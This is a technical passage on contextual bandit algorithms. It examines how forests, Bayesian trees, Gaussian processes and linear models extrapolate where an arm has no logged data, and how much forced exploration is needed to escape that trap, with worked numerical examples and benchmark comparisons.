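Suppose a tree's outermost leaf for arm B holds the 50 of the 1,000 logged trials with x between 0.475 and 0.5. B's mean reward there is about 0.21, so the tree predicts 0.21 for every context above 0.475, including x = 1, where B's true mean reward is 1.0. The standard error of the leaf average is 0.5/√50, or 0.071, which gives a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.35.

The forest avoids the false slope that led the straight line to predict −0.2, but it still ranks B below A, whose reward is 0.5. A greedy algorithm would therefore choose B only below x = 0.125 and lose the same 0.078 per round as before. Comparing the trees would not reveal the problem, because their outermost leaves all contain much the same trials just below x = 0.5 and so all predict roughly 0.2.

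Bladt and Lemvig prove that honest trees converge to the true function, but they assume the density of the data is above some positive number everywhere. For an arm in a bandit, this assumption amounts to overlap. Their proof also requires the leaf around x to shrink to a point, but B's outermost leaf always stretches from just below 0.5 to 1.

If the trials cover the whole range, flexibility helps a lot. A leaf of width 0.05 estimates B's mean to within 0.04, apart from noise, while the best straight line is off by up to 0.3.

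When the data stop at 0.5, a forest also has one advantage over the line, which became more certain about x = 1 with each new trial of B at low x. Those trials never enter the forest's outermost leaf, so its standard error there stays at 0.071. A's reward is about 4.1 standard errors above B's prediction. An upper confidence bound rule that multiplies the standard error by √(2 ln t) would reach a multiplier of 4.1 after about 4,500 rounds and try B at high x. Refitted trees could then put the new trials in a separate leaf.

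The rule can escape here only because the leaf holds few trials. If the log were ten times as large and the leaf held 500 trials, the gap would be 13 standard errors, and the rule would need more rounds to escape than any algorithm could run.

### A simulation that favours the forest

Dimakopoulou and colleagues compared a Thompson sampling bandit based on honest forests with bandits based on ridge regression and the lasso. Each context had ten independent standard normal covariates, but only two, x₀ and x₁, affected the rewards. The mean reward was x₀ for arm 0 and −x₀ for arm 1. For arm 2 it was |x₀| + 1 when x₁ was positive and −(|x₀| + 1) when x₁ was negative. Arm 2 is best whenever x₁ is positive. Otherwise, arm 0 is best if x₀ is positive and arm 1 is best if x₀ is negative.

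The ridge and lasso models included all squares and pairwise interactions, which gave them 65 terms per arm. These extra terms don't help with arm 2, whose best fit is still 1.43·x₁ with randomly assigned arms and unlimited data. A policy based on that fit would choose the wrong arm in about 19% of contexts and lose 1 each time, while the best policy earns 1.30 per round on average. A forest can split at x₁ = 0 and then approximate |x₀| in steps.

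In 100 simulations, each with 500 observations in ten batches, the forest bandit had clearly lower average regret than both the lasso and ridge regressions. The lasso did better than ridge because it dropped more of the irrelevant covariates.

All three bandits assigned arms at random in their first batch, with contexts from the full distribution. The simulation therefore tests how well a model fits the data it has, not how well it extrapolates. In the same researchers' warm-start simulation, all 50 starting observations come from one small square of contexts. They ran only ridge regression there, but a forest would probably fail badly.

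From the starting data, a forest would predict rewards of about 0, 1 and 2 for arms 0, 1 and 2 in every context. With about 17 trials per arm and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, its standard errors would be about 0.024 everywhere. Ordinary least squares with a linear model gave a standard error of about 0.8 at (1, 1), because a line's standard error grows with distance from the data and a leaf's does not. An algorithm using the forest would learn where arm 2 is bad and switch to arm 1 there. But it would never try arm 0, because the predicted reward for arm 0 is about 40 standard errors below that for arm 1, and it would end up with half the reward of the best policy.

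### How a complex model makes assignment erratic

A flexible model can also worsen the data that the algorithm collects later. That is why ridge regression had higher regret than the lasso in the test with 60 covariates, although the two predicted about equally well on randomly assigned data. In that test, fourteen covariates had strong effects that were the same for all arms, and the algorithms learned from batches of only ten observations.

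Suppose each unit of one of the strong covariates adds 1 to every arm's reward, so the covariate should not influence the choice of arm. From a few observations per arm, ridge regression might estimate its effect as 0.7 for arm 0 and 0.4 for arm 1. The algorithm would then favour arm 0 for people with high values of the covariate, who do well under any arm. If arm 0's next observations come from people one unit above average and the estimated effect is still 0.7, arm 0 will look 0.3 better than it is.

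This bias adds to the noise from extreme propensities. At first, the lasso leaves out most of the weaker covariates, so fewer covariates can distort the assignment.

Dimakopoulou and colleagues warn that a forest bandit has the same weakness as ridge regression. They suggest fitting a shallow decision tree to the estimated best choices and running Thompson sampling or an upper confidence bound rule within each leaf. They argue that this smoother assignment loses little reward while the estimates are still noisy and gives better data for later batches. They did not simulate the proposal.

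### From decision stumps to tree ensembles

*Tree Ensembles for Contextual Bandits* (Nilsson, Johansson and colleagues, 2024) describes two earlier bandit methods built on trees. Bandit Forest (Féraud and co-authors, 2016) uses trees with a single split, called stumps. It requires binary features and eliminates arms one at a time as they prove worse. TreeBootstrap (Elmachtoub and co-authors, 2017) fits one full tree per arm to a bootstrap sample and chooses the arm with the highest prediction, which imitates Thompson sampling. In tests by Elmachtoub and co-authors, TreeBootstrap usually beat Bandit Forest. For arm B, however, every bootstrap sample would again end near x = 0.5, and the tree fit to it would predict roughly 0.2.

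Nilsson and colleagues use whole ensembles, either random forests or boosted trees, in which each new tree fits the errors left by the trees before it. If tree n contributes oₙ to the prediction, and its leaf holds cₙ observations whose contributions have variance sₙ², the uncertainty of the total prediction is

σ̂² = Σₙ sₙ²/cₙ

The Thompson sampling version, TETS, draws each arm's reward from a normal distribution with mean Σₙ oₙ and variance σ̂². The upper confidence bound version, TEUCB, adds a bonus computed from the same variance to that mean.

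The formula treats the trees as independent, although they all learn from the same data. Nilsson and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption may not hold in practice. For a forest of 100 trees whose outermost leaves each hold 50 trials of B, σ̂ would be 0.007 at x = 1, a tenth of the standard error of one leaf. A's reward would then be about 41 standard deviations above B's prediction instead of 4.1.

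Nilsson and colleagues also fit one ensemble to all arms, with the arm's label as a feature. If a tree splits on x near 0.5 before it splits on the label, only A's trials remain to the right of the split, and the tree predicts A's reward of 0.5 for both arms there. Other trees would still predict 0.2 for B, so the ensemble's prediction for B would lie between 0.2 and 0.5, still below its prediction for A.

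These weaknesses did not appear in the benchmarks, which turned four public classification data sets into bandit problems of up to 10,000 rounds. On the Adult census data, average regret was between 1,530 and 1,570 for the four combinations of rule and ensemble, about 1,930 to 1,970 for neural networks, and 2,110 to 2,250 for linear models. On Mushroom, the four combinations had average regrets of 58 to 79, while the linear models had 666 and 892. TreeBootstrap did slightly better on a data set with seven arms. But every tree-based method began with ten random choices per arm, and the contexts arrived in random order, so no arm lacked data over a large region of contexts. Nilsson and colleagues do not analyse regret theoretically.

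### Thompson sampling with Bayesian forests

Deng and colleagues replaced the approximate uncertainty with a Bayesian posterior. Bayesian additive regression trees, or BART, represent a function as the sum of many small trees and place a prior on their shapes and leaf values. Deng and colleagues' algorithm, BFTS, gives each arm its own sum of 100 trees. A node at depth d splits with prior probability 0.45^d, which is 100% for the first node, 45% for its children and about 20% for its grandchildren.

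The algorithm first tries each arm five times in turn. Then, in each round, it draws one set of trees per arm from the posterior and chooses the arm with the highest predicted reward.

Deng and colleagues prove that an ideal version of BFTS has an expected regret of at most

Kσ·√(2T·m·Ψ)

where m is the number of trees per arm and Ψ grows only logarithmically with T. The program they ran differs from the ideal version in several ways:

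| | Ideal BFTS, which the theorem covers | BFTS as run |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior | exact draws in every round | approximate draws from a simulation, rerun about 55 times in 10,000 rounds with two arms |
| True rewards | functions drawn from the BART prior | mostly other functions |
| Noise | normal with known variance | estimated variance, and only 0 or 1 as rewards in the classification tasks |
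| Thresholds | a fixed grid | quantiles of the observed contexts |

The simulations did not fully converge. A standard diagnostic that should be close to 1 had medians between 1.19 and 1.90 at round 10,000. But the resulting choices were fairly stable, and longer simulations brought little improvement.

Extrapolation depends mostly on which split thresholds the trees can use. A fixed grid over [0, 1] would allow splits between 0.5 and 1. The leaves beyond those splits would have no data, so their values would come from the prior. By a rough calculation, the posterior for B at x = 1 would have a standard deviation of about 0.6, and Thompson sampling would try B there about a third of the time. If thresholds are allowed only at observed contexts and empty leaves are rejected, every tree gives B the same value at x = 1 as at the largest context below 0.5 where B was tried.

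In *Local Gaussian process extrapolation for BART models with applications to causal inference*, Wang, He and Hahn (2022) identify this as a general defect of standard BART software. The model should return to its prior far from the data, but the software never samples thresholds beyond the data, so it greatly understates the uncertainty there.

### What the BFTS experiments tested

BFTS had the best average rank among six algorithms, both on eight simulated problems and on nine classification data sets. The table gives average regret on five of the data sets after 10,000 rounds (8,124 for Mushroom). The TETS results are for its boosted-tree version.

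| Problem | BFTS | TETS | Linear Thompson sampling | LinUCB | Neural Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman | 688 | 2,397 | 8,735 | 26,305 | 11,942 |
| Friedman, sparse and disjoint | 660 | 5,010 | 8,222 | 10,219 | 1,445 |
| Linear | 636 | 889 | 275 | 91 | 595 |
| Mushroom | 54 | 77 | 501 | 415 | 789 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 4,385 | 4,080 | 6,758 | 7,392 | 1,701 |

When the true reward function was linear, LinUCB had a seventh of BFTS's regret, so a flexible model can do much worse than a correctly specified linear one. On images, the neural network performed best by a wide margin.

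In the first row's problem, arm 2's mean reward equals arm 1's plus 5·sin(πx₁x₂). This term is never negative because the covariates lie between 0 and 1, so arm 2 is at least as good in every context. An algorithm that always chose arm 1 would have a regret of about 26,200, so LinUCB must have chosen arm 1 almost always in all 12 runs. Linear Thompson sampling's average regret of 8,735, with a standard deviation of 12,353, would result if it always chose arm 1 in four of its 12 runs and had almost no regret in the other eight.

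The likely reason is that the linear models initially predict 0 for every arm. Rewards in this problem average about 14, so the first arm they try looks far better than the other. BFTS tries both arms five times before using its model to choose, so part of its advantage here probably comes from those ten rounds and not from the trees. The sparse and disjoint version is a better test of flexibility because the best arm there depends on the context.

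Deng and colleagues also checked calibration, that is, whether 95% intervals contain the true mean reward 95% of the time. In the sparse and disjoint problem, BFTS's intervals did so 94.4% of the time at round 10,000, while most of the other algorithms' intervals were clearly too narrow. The check averaged over all arms and 40 contexts per problem, drawn from the same distribution as those in the bandit run. It therefore covers some contexts where an arm is rarely chosen, but none outside the range of the data. Average coverage can also be close to 95% even if the intervals for a few combinations of context and arm always miss the true mean.

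The most realistic test used data from a trial of Drink Less, an app for adults at risk of hazardous drinking. Each evening for 30 days, the app randomly assigned each of 349 participants to receive no message, a standard message or a varied one, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The reward was 1 if the participant opened the app within an hour. Deng and colleagues replayed the 10,470 decisions and updated each algorithm only when its choice matched the recorded one, which happened 31% of the time for BFTS.

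The final BFTS policy would raise the rate of app openings by an estimated 38% over random messages, from about 9.0% to 12.5%. The best linear algorithm reached about 12.3%, and the difference of 0.2 percentage points is well within the uncertainty of the estimates. The trial used every option at least 30% of the time in every context, so it could not show what BFTS does where an option has no data.

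### Adding uncertainty beyond the last leaf

Wang and colleagues repair BART by attaching a Gaussian process to each leaf. If a new context lies outside the range of the training data in its leaf, the Gaussian process makes the prediction instead of the leaf's constant. Its uncertainty grows with distance from the data, up to a limit set by the variance of the observed rewards. For arm B, this limit is a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the 95% interval far from the data would extend about 1 in each direction from the leaf value of 0.2. This interval would include both A's reward and B's true mean at x = 1. In simulations, the method came close to the intended coverage outside the data without making the intervals much longer.

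Andonovikj, Džeroski and Boškoski (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees*, do something similar with a single tree. Their model measures how far a context is from the centre of its leaf's data, in units of the data's spread, and shifts gradually from the leaf average to a Gaussian process as this distance grows. For B's outermost leaf, x = 1 is about 71 standard deviations from the centre, so the prediction would come entirely from the Gaussian process.

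Other fixes change the prediction instead of its uncertainty. The forest method in *Progression* (2024) transforms the data and then extrapolates along a straight line. Since B's rewards fall towards the edge of the logged data, the extrapolation would probably continue the fall and be less accurate than a constant prediction.

Neither kind of repair provides the missing rewards. Wider intervals help a bandit only if it uses them to choose arms, as Thompson sampling does.

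### The price of assuming very little

Some nonparametric bandits have guarantees of sublinear regret because they try arms throughout the context space. A typical method divides the contexts into bins and keeps trying the arms in each bin until one is clearly worse. It doesn't extrapolate from one end of the range to the other, so it would try B at high x.

Jiang and Ma (2025), in *The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits*, give the conditions under which such methods work with two arms. The density of contexts must have positive upper and lower bounds. Mean rewards must be smooth, so that contexts at distance r have means that differ by at most L·r^β, with β at most 1. Finally, the probability that the gap between the arms is positive but at most δ must be at most of order δ^α. If the algorithm can update after every round, the best possible regret is then of order

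T^(1 − β(1 + α)/(2β + d))

up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of context features. The table shows the case β = 1 and α = 0, which limits how steep the reward functions are but says nothing about the gap. It ignores constants and logarithms.

| Context features | Regret grows like | Average loss per round after a million rounds | Rounds until the average loss is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
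| 1 | T^(2/3) | 0.01 | 1,000 |
| 2 | T^(3/4) | 0.03 | 10,000 |
| 5 | T^(6/7) | 0.14 | 10 million |
| 10 | T^(11/12) | 0.32 | 10¹² |
| 20 | T^(21/22) | 0.53 | 10²² |

Each additional feature multiplies the number of bins, and therefore the number of rounds needed, by ten. A linear model avoids this growth only by extrapolating.

Arm B's problem is easy by this standard. It has one feature, and the gap between the arms is proportional to the distance from the nearest point where the best arm changes, so α = 1. Regret can then grow as slowly as T^(1/3), or about 100 after a million rounds, compared with 78,000 for the trapped algorithm.

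Many trials can update their policy only a few times. For arm B, Jiang and Ma's formula gives a regret of about 4,000 after a million rounds with two batches, 700 with three and 200 with five, again ignoring constants. These figures assume that the algorithm is given α. Otherwise regret is higher, and the increase grows as a power of T unless the number of batches is at least of order log log T. Unknown smoothness is a harder problem, because no algorithm can achieve the best rate for every β without being given β, even with unlimited updates.

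Sparse models offer a middle course. *Sparse Nonparametric Contextual Bandits* (Flynn, Olkhovskaya and Rognon-Vael, 2025) assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of a few features from an infinite set of candidates. With K arms, s relevant features and d numbers describing each candidate, regret over T rounds can be as low as order √(K·s·d·T), up to logarithmic factors. For two arms, five relevant features and d = 10, that is an average of about 0.01 per round over a million rounds.

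Flynn and colleagues prove this for "feel-good" Thompson sampling, which explores more because it favours models that predict high rewards. Deng and colleagues also need a feel-good variant of BFTS for their guarantee about fixed smooth reward functions, because standard Thompson sampling can explore too little. Flynn and colleagues' sparse result still assumes realizability, meaning that the true reward function must be a sparse combination of the candidates.

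### Gaussian processes, neural networks and semiparametric models

When a Gaussian process is the whole reward model, its predictions far from the data return to the prior mean, and its uncertainty returns to the prior level. What counts as far depends on the length scale, the distance over which rewards stay similar under the model. If that is 0.1, the trials of B below 0.5 provide almost no information about x = 1, and an algorithm that responds to uncertainty will probably try B there. With a length scale of several units, the process behaves almost like a straight-line model, including its false certainty. People often estimate the length scale from the data, and the mean rewards in B's log fall in a perfectly straight line, which would favour a long estimate. Exact computation also becomes slow, because the time it takes grows with the cube of the number of rounds.

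A neural network with the common ReLU units is piecewise linear. Beyond its last bend it extrapolates along a straight line, and B's log doesn't determine where that bend should be or what slope the line should have after it. According to Flynn and colleagues, neural bandit algorithms typically operate in a regime where the network behaves like a kernel method, a close relative of the Gaussian process, so their regret grows with dimension in the same way.

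Semiparametric models are flexible about one part of the reward and strict about the rest. Krishnamurthy, Wu and Syrgkanis (2018), in *Semiparametric Contextual Bandits*, assume

reward = θ′z(x, a) + f(x) + noise

where z(x, a) holds the features of arm a in context x. The baseline f can be any bounded function and may even change adversarially from round to round. It is the same for all arms, so it doesn't affect which is best. In the salt trial, f would describe how often participants open the app without a notification, and only the effect of the notification would have to be linear.

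Their algorithm, BOSE, chooses at random among the arms it has not ruled out. It then takes the chosen arm's feature vector and subtracts the average feature vector under its choice probabilities. The difference averages to zero in every context, so its product with the baseline f does too, and f cannot bias the estimate of θ. If an algorithm chooses deterministically, the difference is always zero and the algorithm learns nothing this way. Krishnamurthy, Wu and Syrgkanis prove that every deterministic algorithm, including LinUCB, has regret of at least T/2 on some problem with two arms and two features, while BOSE's regret is at most of order d√T, up to a logarithmic factor.

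BOSE would not solve the problem with arm B, where the baseline is simple but the difference between the arms is not. B's reward minus A's is 0.1 − 0.8x up to x = 0.5 and then bends upwards. If the features are an intercept and x for each arm, BOSE would extend the first line to −0.7 at x = 1, where the true difference is +0.5. With enough data from low x, it would rule out B at x = 1.

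## How much forced exploration is needed, and what does it cost?

BOSE, the forests and the straight line all fail at high x because the log contains no trials of arm B there. Forced exploration provides such trials by making the algorithm choose arms at random, at a set rate or on a set schedule, whatever its model predicts.

### Why the rate cannot be zero

*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) studies decisions such as lending, where a bank finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. The bank lends to everyone whose predicted chance of repayment exceeds a cutoff, refits its model to the loans it made, and repeats. An update is non-exploring if the new rule rejects everyone the old rule rejected.

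Suppose the first rule is too strict, so that it rejects some applicants whom the best rule would accept. To reach the best rule, at least one update has to start accepting people whom the bank used to reject. If update t is non-exploring with probability at least 1 − δₜ, the chance that any update up to T does this is at most the sum of the δₜ. Therefore

P(the rule after T updates is not the best one) ≥ 1 − Σₜ δₜ

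Some learning methods change a rule only when it makes errors on the training data. If the bank's rule makes no errors on the people it accepts, every δₜ is zero and the bank never reaches the best rule, even though the best rule is a deterministic cutoff.

The theorem shows that deterministic rules can fail, but they don't always, because a model may predict high enough repayment rates below the cutoff to lower it without forced exploration. Kilbertus and colleagues simulated a bank that needs 70% of its loans repaid, drawing 10,000 credit scores for each starting cutoff. Starting cutoffs of 650 or higher led to useless lending rules however much data the bank collected, while lower cutoffs could lead to nearly optimal rules.

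They also prove that data from any policy that accepts everyone with some probability above zero are enough to estimate the value of every other policy by inverse propensity weighting. If such a policy accepts all the applicants whom the best rule accepts, and accepts the others with probability 1/n, its value approaches that of the best rule as n grows. The bank does not strictly need randomness, since it could instead accept every hundredth applicant whom it would otherwise reject.

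### Counting the trials

So in theory any positive rate is enough, but a low rate can take very long. Suppose an algorithm chooses at random among K arms in a share ε of rounds. In T rounds, a region that contains a share q of the contexts gets on average

ε·q·T / K

random trials of each arm. Arm B is truly better than A above x = 0.6875, which is 31.25% of contexts. With ε = 5% and two arms, 1,000 rounds bring 7.8 random trials of B in that region.

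B's advantage there averages 0.25, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. After 16 trials, the standard error of B's average reward is 0.125, so the advantage is two standard errors. This takes about 2,050 rounds. In general, an average advantage of Δ reaches two standard errors after about

T = 4Kσ² / (ε·q·Δ²)

rounds, if the other arm's mean is already known. Halving the advantage makes the wait four times as long. With ten arms and a region that holds only 1% of contexts, the same advantage of 0.25 would take 320,000 rounds to show up.

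Forced exploration sacrifices little reward in this example. A random choice between A and B earns 0.084 less than the best choice on average, so exploring in 5% of rounds loses about 0.004 per round, or about 9 over the 2,050 rounds. An algorithm that then corrected its mistake completely would stop losing 0.078 per round and recover the reward lost to exploration in about 120 rounds.

### What a straight line does with the new data

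Whether the algorithm corrects its mistake depends on its model. If it explores in 5% of rounds forever and fits one unweighted straight line to all of B's trials, there are two policies for which the data collected under the policy leads the algorithm to choose that same policy again.

Under the better one, the line settles near −0.16 + 1.07x. The algorithm chooses B above roughly x = 0.62 but stops choosing it near zero, where B is slightly better than A. These wrong choices lose about 0.01 of reward per round, of which 0.006 comes from contexts near zero and would remain with any amount of data. The random trials add 0.004 to the loss.

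Under the worse policy, the line is almost flat, at about 0.504 − 0.018x, and the algorithm chooses B only below x = 0.25. The random trials at high x raise the right-hand end of the line and move the crossing point to the right. The algorithm then tries B between 0.125 and 0.25, where B earns less than A, and those rewards lower the line again. The loss is 0.084 per round, slightly more than without exploration.

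| Share of random rounds | Better limit: chooses B above | Loss per round | Worse limit: chooses B below | Loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.66 | 0.008 | 0.20 | 0.080 |
| 5% | 0.62 | 0.014 | 0.25 | 0.084 |
| 10% | 0.59 | 0.020 | no such limit | – |

The losses include the random trials. The worse limit disappears at an exploration rate of about 6%. Below that rate, the data on average pull an algorithm that starts from the pilot log towards the worse limit, although at 5% the line is so flat there that noise could move some runs away from that limit. In the two-context example from Guo and Xu, a 1% exploration floor likewise left LinUCB with two limits, both bad.

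An algorithm at the worse limit collects plenty of evidence against its policy. After a million rounds with 5% forced exploration, it has about 7,800 random trials of B above x = 0.6875, and B's advantage in them is 44 standard errors. But it also has far more trials at low x, and the line must fit those too. Inverse propensity weighting would give the line 0.3 + 0.4x and a total loss of about 0.037 per round, which is between the losses at the two limits. A model that allowed a bend at x = 0.5 would lose only 0.004 per round, all of it from the random trials.

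### How fast exploration can fade

With a constant exploration rate, the reward lost to exploration grows in proportion to the number of rounds. At a 5% rate, the random rounds in the two-arm example lose about 4,200 in reward over a million rounds, most of it long after it is clear which arm is better.

The simplest alternative is to explore first and commit later. Suppose an algorithm chooses at random for n rounds and then follows the best-looking policy for the rest. With rewards between 0 and 1, the first phase costs at most n. Each arm gets about n/K trials, so the estimates are off by something like √(K/n), and acting on them can cost that much in every later round. Ignoring constants, the total is

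n + T·√(K/n)

With K arms and T rounds, regret is smallest when the algorithm explores for n = K^(1/3)·(T/2)^(2/3) rounds, and it then grows like T^(2/3). For two arms and a million rounds, the algorithm would explore for about 7,900 rounds and have a regret of about 24,000.

That calculation overstates the loss when the gap between the arms shrinks steadily towards the point where the best arm changes, as it does for A and B. An error of size δ in the estimates then causes wrong choices only in contexts where the gap, and so the loss, is below δ. The share of such contexts is proportional to δ, so the average loss per round is of order δ², or K/n. The total becomes n + T·K/n, which grows only like √T if n is well chosen. If the algorithm keeps learning after the first phase, its loss in round t is of order 1/t, which adds up to about ln T.

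In *A Linear Response Bandit Problem*, Goldenshluger and Zeevi prove that this logarithmic rate is achievable with two arms and linear rewards, and that no algorithm can make regret grow more slowly on all such problems. Their algorithm makes about √T wrong choices, but nearly all are in contexts where the arms are almost equally good. Regardless of context, it tries each arm at fixed times that become exponentially rarer, such as the rounds closest to e^0.1, e^0.2, e^0.3 and so on. In their simulations, regret grew roughly in proportion to log T, and about eight times as fast with twelve features as with two.

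Under other schedules, the number of forced trials also grows logarithmically with the number of rounds. *DTR Bandit* (2020), a paper on two-stage decisions, follows Bastani and Bayati in giving each arm a fixed block of trials whenever the run roughly doubles in length. With blocks of five, each arm would get 85 forced trials in a million rounds. *Provably Efficient High-Dimensional Bandit Learning with Batched Feedbacks* (2023) analyses random exploration with probability t₀/t in round t, where t₀ is at least 20 times the number of arms.

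The table applies five schedules to arms A and B over a million rounds. The losses cover only the exploring rounds.

| Schedule | Exploring rounds | Trials of B above 0.6875 | Reward lost | Rounds until the 16th such trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of all rounds | 50,000 | 7,800 | 4,200 | 2,050 |
| the first 7,900 rounds | 7,900 | 1,200 | 670 | 100 |
| probability 1/√t | 2,000 | 310 | 170 | 2,700 |
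| probability 40/t, at most 1 | 450 | 70 | 38 | 190 |
| fixed times e^0.1, e^0.2, … for each arm | 280 | 43 | 23 | 170 |

The last two schedules require little forced exploration, but they are risky when the model is wrong. After a million rounds, an algorithm on the last schedule might have 43 trials of B above 0.6875 and 125,000 greedy trials below 0.125. An unweighted line fitted to all of these trials would hardly differ from the original 0.6 − 0.8x.

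Goldenshluger and Zeevi's algorithm has a partial defence, because it keeps two fits for each arm, one to the forced trials alone and one to all the data. If the rewards predicted by the forced-trial fits differ by more than h/2, the algorithm chooses the arm with the higher prediction. Otherwise it uses the fits to all the data to choose. The forced trials of B cover the whole range of x, so the line fitted to them is close to 0.3 + 0.4x, much as the random rounds in Epsilon-FALCON keep its model close to the best linear approximation.

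The outcome then depends on the setting h. The forced-trial line for B is never more than 0.2 from A's reward of 0.5. With h = 1, the value in the published simulations, the algorithm would therefore ignore the forced fits and stay trapped. With h = 0.2, it would use them above x = 0.75 and choose B there. The new data would move B's other line towards −0.6 + 1.6x, and the long-run loss would fall to about 0.006 per round. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that rewards are linear.

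Bastani and Bayati, in *Online Decision-Making with High-Dimensional Covariates*, extend forced sampling to problems with many features by fitting the lasso instead of least squares. If only s of the d features matter, regret is at most of order s²·(ln T + ln d)², so irrelevant features add little regret. They tested the method on records of patients who took warfarin, a blood thinner whose right dose varies from person to person. After 200 patients, it chose doses better than the policy doctors use in practice, but a small number of patients faced a higher risk of a wrong dose.

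### Does exploration pay in practice?

The largest comparison suggests that forced exploration is often unnecessary. Bietti, Agarwal and Langford (2021), in *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off*, turned 524 public data sets, most of them classification tasks, into bandit problems. All the algorithms used linear models. RegCB, which picks the arm with the most favourable confidence limit, performed best overall, and the greedy algorithm was a close second.

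Bietti and colleagues compared the greedy algorithm with epsilon-greedy at 2% exploration on 317 classification data sets that they had not used for tuning. The greedy algorithm did significantly better on 58 and significantly worse on 6, with no significant difference on the other 253. They also tested an algorithm called Cover with and without a small amount of uniform exploration. The version without it won on 153 data sets and lost on 9.

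The greedy algorithm's rank depended on how losses were coded, however. When Bietti and colleagues coded a wrong answer as a loss of 1 and a right one as 0, instead of 0 and −1, the greedy algorithm lost to RegCB on 67 data sets and won on 5. On some data sets, Cover without uniform exploration did far better than both, and the researchers suggest that wrong modelling assumptions may be the reason.

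The greedy algorithm may succeed because varied contexts can replace deliberate exploration when a linear model is correct. In *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017) prove that with two arms, the greedy algorithm achieves logarithmic regret if the contexts still vary in every direction within whichever half of the context space an arm is chosen in. *A Note on Performance Limitations in Bandit Problems with Side Information* shows that without enough diversity, no algorithm can keep the expected number of wrong choices bounded.

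The benchmark was unlikely to reveal the kind of failure that occurs with arm B. The researchers shuffled the data sets, so every algorithm received contexts from the whole range from the start. No algorithm began with a pilot log that covered only half the contexts for one arm.

The runs were also short, since 362 of the 516 multiclass data sets have at most 1,000 examples. In the arm B example, 1,000 rounds with 2% exploration would try B about three times in the contexts where it is better. Exploration in such a run would reduce reward, and the run would end before the algorithm could benefit from it.

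Moreover, 402 of these data sets have only two classes, so if one arm is right with probability 0.3 in some context, the other is right with probability 0.7. A greedy algorithm that chooses the worse arm therefore gets poor rewards, which lower its predicted reward for that arm and make it more likely to switch. Arm A's rewards don't have this effect, because it earns a steady 0.5 whether or not arm B is better.

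Counting wins also hides how badly an algorithm loses. Getting stuck forever on one data set counts as one loss, the same as learning slightly too slowly. Bietti and colleagues say a key limitation is that their data do not change over time, which they attribute to the shortage of public bandit data.

*Instance-Dependent Complexity of Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tests newer algorithms on a simplified version of the benchmark that uses the same 516 data sets, so the same cautions apply.

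Kilbertus and colleagues found a clearer benefit from exploration in experiments where the algorithm learns nothing from a rejection. In one simulation, the chance of a good outcome rose steadily with a score, but a logistic model fit this relationship badly. Policies that accepted people at random with varying probabilities found the best cutoff, while the deterministic rules got stuck at worse ones.

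They also had the algorithms decide whom to release on parole, using records of offenders in Broward County, Florida. The deterministic rule led slightly at first. After 100 of the 200 updates, the exploring policies were ahead, even in the total reward collected while learning. But these records probably have the same gap as the simulated decisions, because nobody can observe whether someone who was never released would have reoffended.

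### Objections and replies

Slivkins and colleagues list three practical objections to exploration. It can be wasteful or risky for the current user, while the benefit goes mostly to later users. It complicates the system and needs support from engineers and managers. Finally, users who choose for themselves may not want to explore. For example, a shopping site can't force anyone to buy and review an unfamiliar product.

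The first objection is most serious in medicine. Bastani and colleagues point out that it may be unethical to give a patient any treatment other than the one that looks best. In marketing, a badly chosen advertisement can permanently lose a customer. Kilbertus and colleagues reject releasing defendants by coin toss.

But the treatment "looks best" only according to the model, which may be wrong exactly where nobody has tried the alternative. The fitted line for B predicts that each trial above x = 0.6875 will lower reward by 0.575 on average, when it actually raises reward by 0.25. Exploration lowers reward only for users between x = 0.125 and x = 0.6875, who lose 0.15 on average per trial of B.

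This is a reason to choose carefully where to explore. B's log contains no contexts above 0.5, which the designers can see without looking at the rewards. They could choose between A and B at random, with equal probability, for everyone above 0.5 and change nothing for everyone else. They would then have 16 trials of B above 0.6875 after about 100 rounds instead of 2,050, and only 26 people would have received B. They would have to act on that comparison directly or fit a nonlinear model, because adding 26 trials to the 1,000 old ones would barely change a fitted line.

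Kilbertus and colleagues propose another way to limit the harm. Their semi-logistic policy gives a loan to every applicant the model predicts is creditworthy and randomises only among the rest, with a lower chance of acceptance for those with worse predictions.

Bastani and colleagues' Greedy-First algorithm explores only if it has to. It starts greedily and tests whether each arm gets varied enough contexts. If an arm fails the test, the algorithm switches to a standard exploring method. In their simulations, it beat Thompson sampling and upper confidence bound algorithms. But the test relies on the linear model, so B's trials below 0.125 could pass it even though the line is wrong.

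Lowering the floor from 5% to 1% is another compromise, but by the counting rule, the 16 trials then take about 10,200 rounds. The incentive problem also lengthens the wait. If the system can only recommend an arm and one user in ten follows an unusual recommendation, the trials take ten times as long. Slivkins and colleagues note that a platform can give users reasons to explore, though this adds cost and complexity.

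The objection that exploration is hard to implement is now weaker for common algorithms. Bietti and colleagues made all the methods they compared available in Vowpal Wabbit, an open-source learning library that production systems already use. A team still has to record the propensity of every choice, or the data will be much less useful later.

The log's value for later evaluation is a reason to explore. If the algorithm chooses uniformly at random between two arms 5% of the time, every propensity is at least 0.025 and no inverse propensity weight exceeds 40. An analyst can then use the log to evaluate policies that nobody had thought of during the run. Bietti and colleagues tested this by estimating the reward of a purely random policy from each algorithm's log. Epsilon-greedy's logs gave good estimates, especially on data sets with at least 10,000 examples. The logs from the greedy algorithm,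 RegCB, and Cover without uniform exploration gave poor estimates.

*Proportional Response* (Krishnamurthy, Athey and colleagues, 2023) proves that there is a trade-off between earning reward during an experiment and learning a good policy for use afterwards. Its algorithm has a setting ω between 1 and the number of arms. On favourable problems, where the model is correct and the best arm is clearly ahead in every context, raising ω can shrink the final policy's shortfall by a factor of √ω, but regret during the experiment grows by the same factor. With ten arms, that factor can reach about 3.2. The paper also shows that, for long enough experiments, no algorithm can do substantially better on both. There is therefore reason to explore much more in a trial with 1,000 participants that will guide the treatment of a million people than on a website that keeps learning from every visitor.
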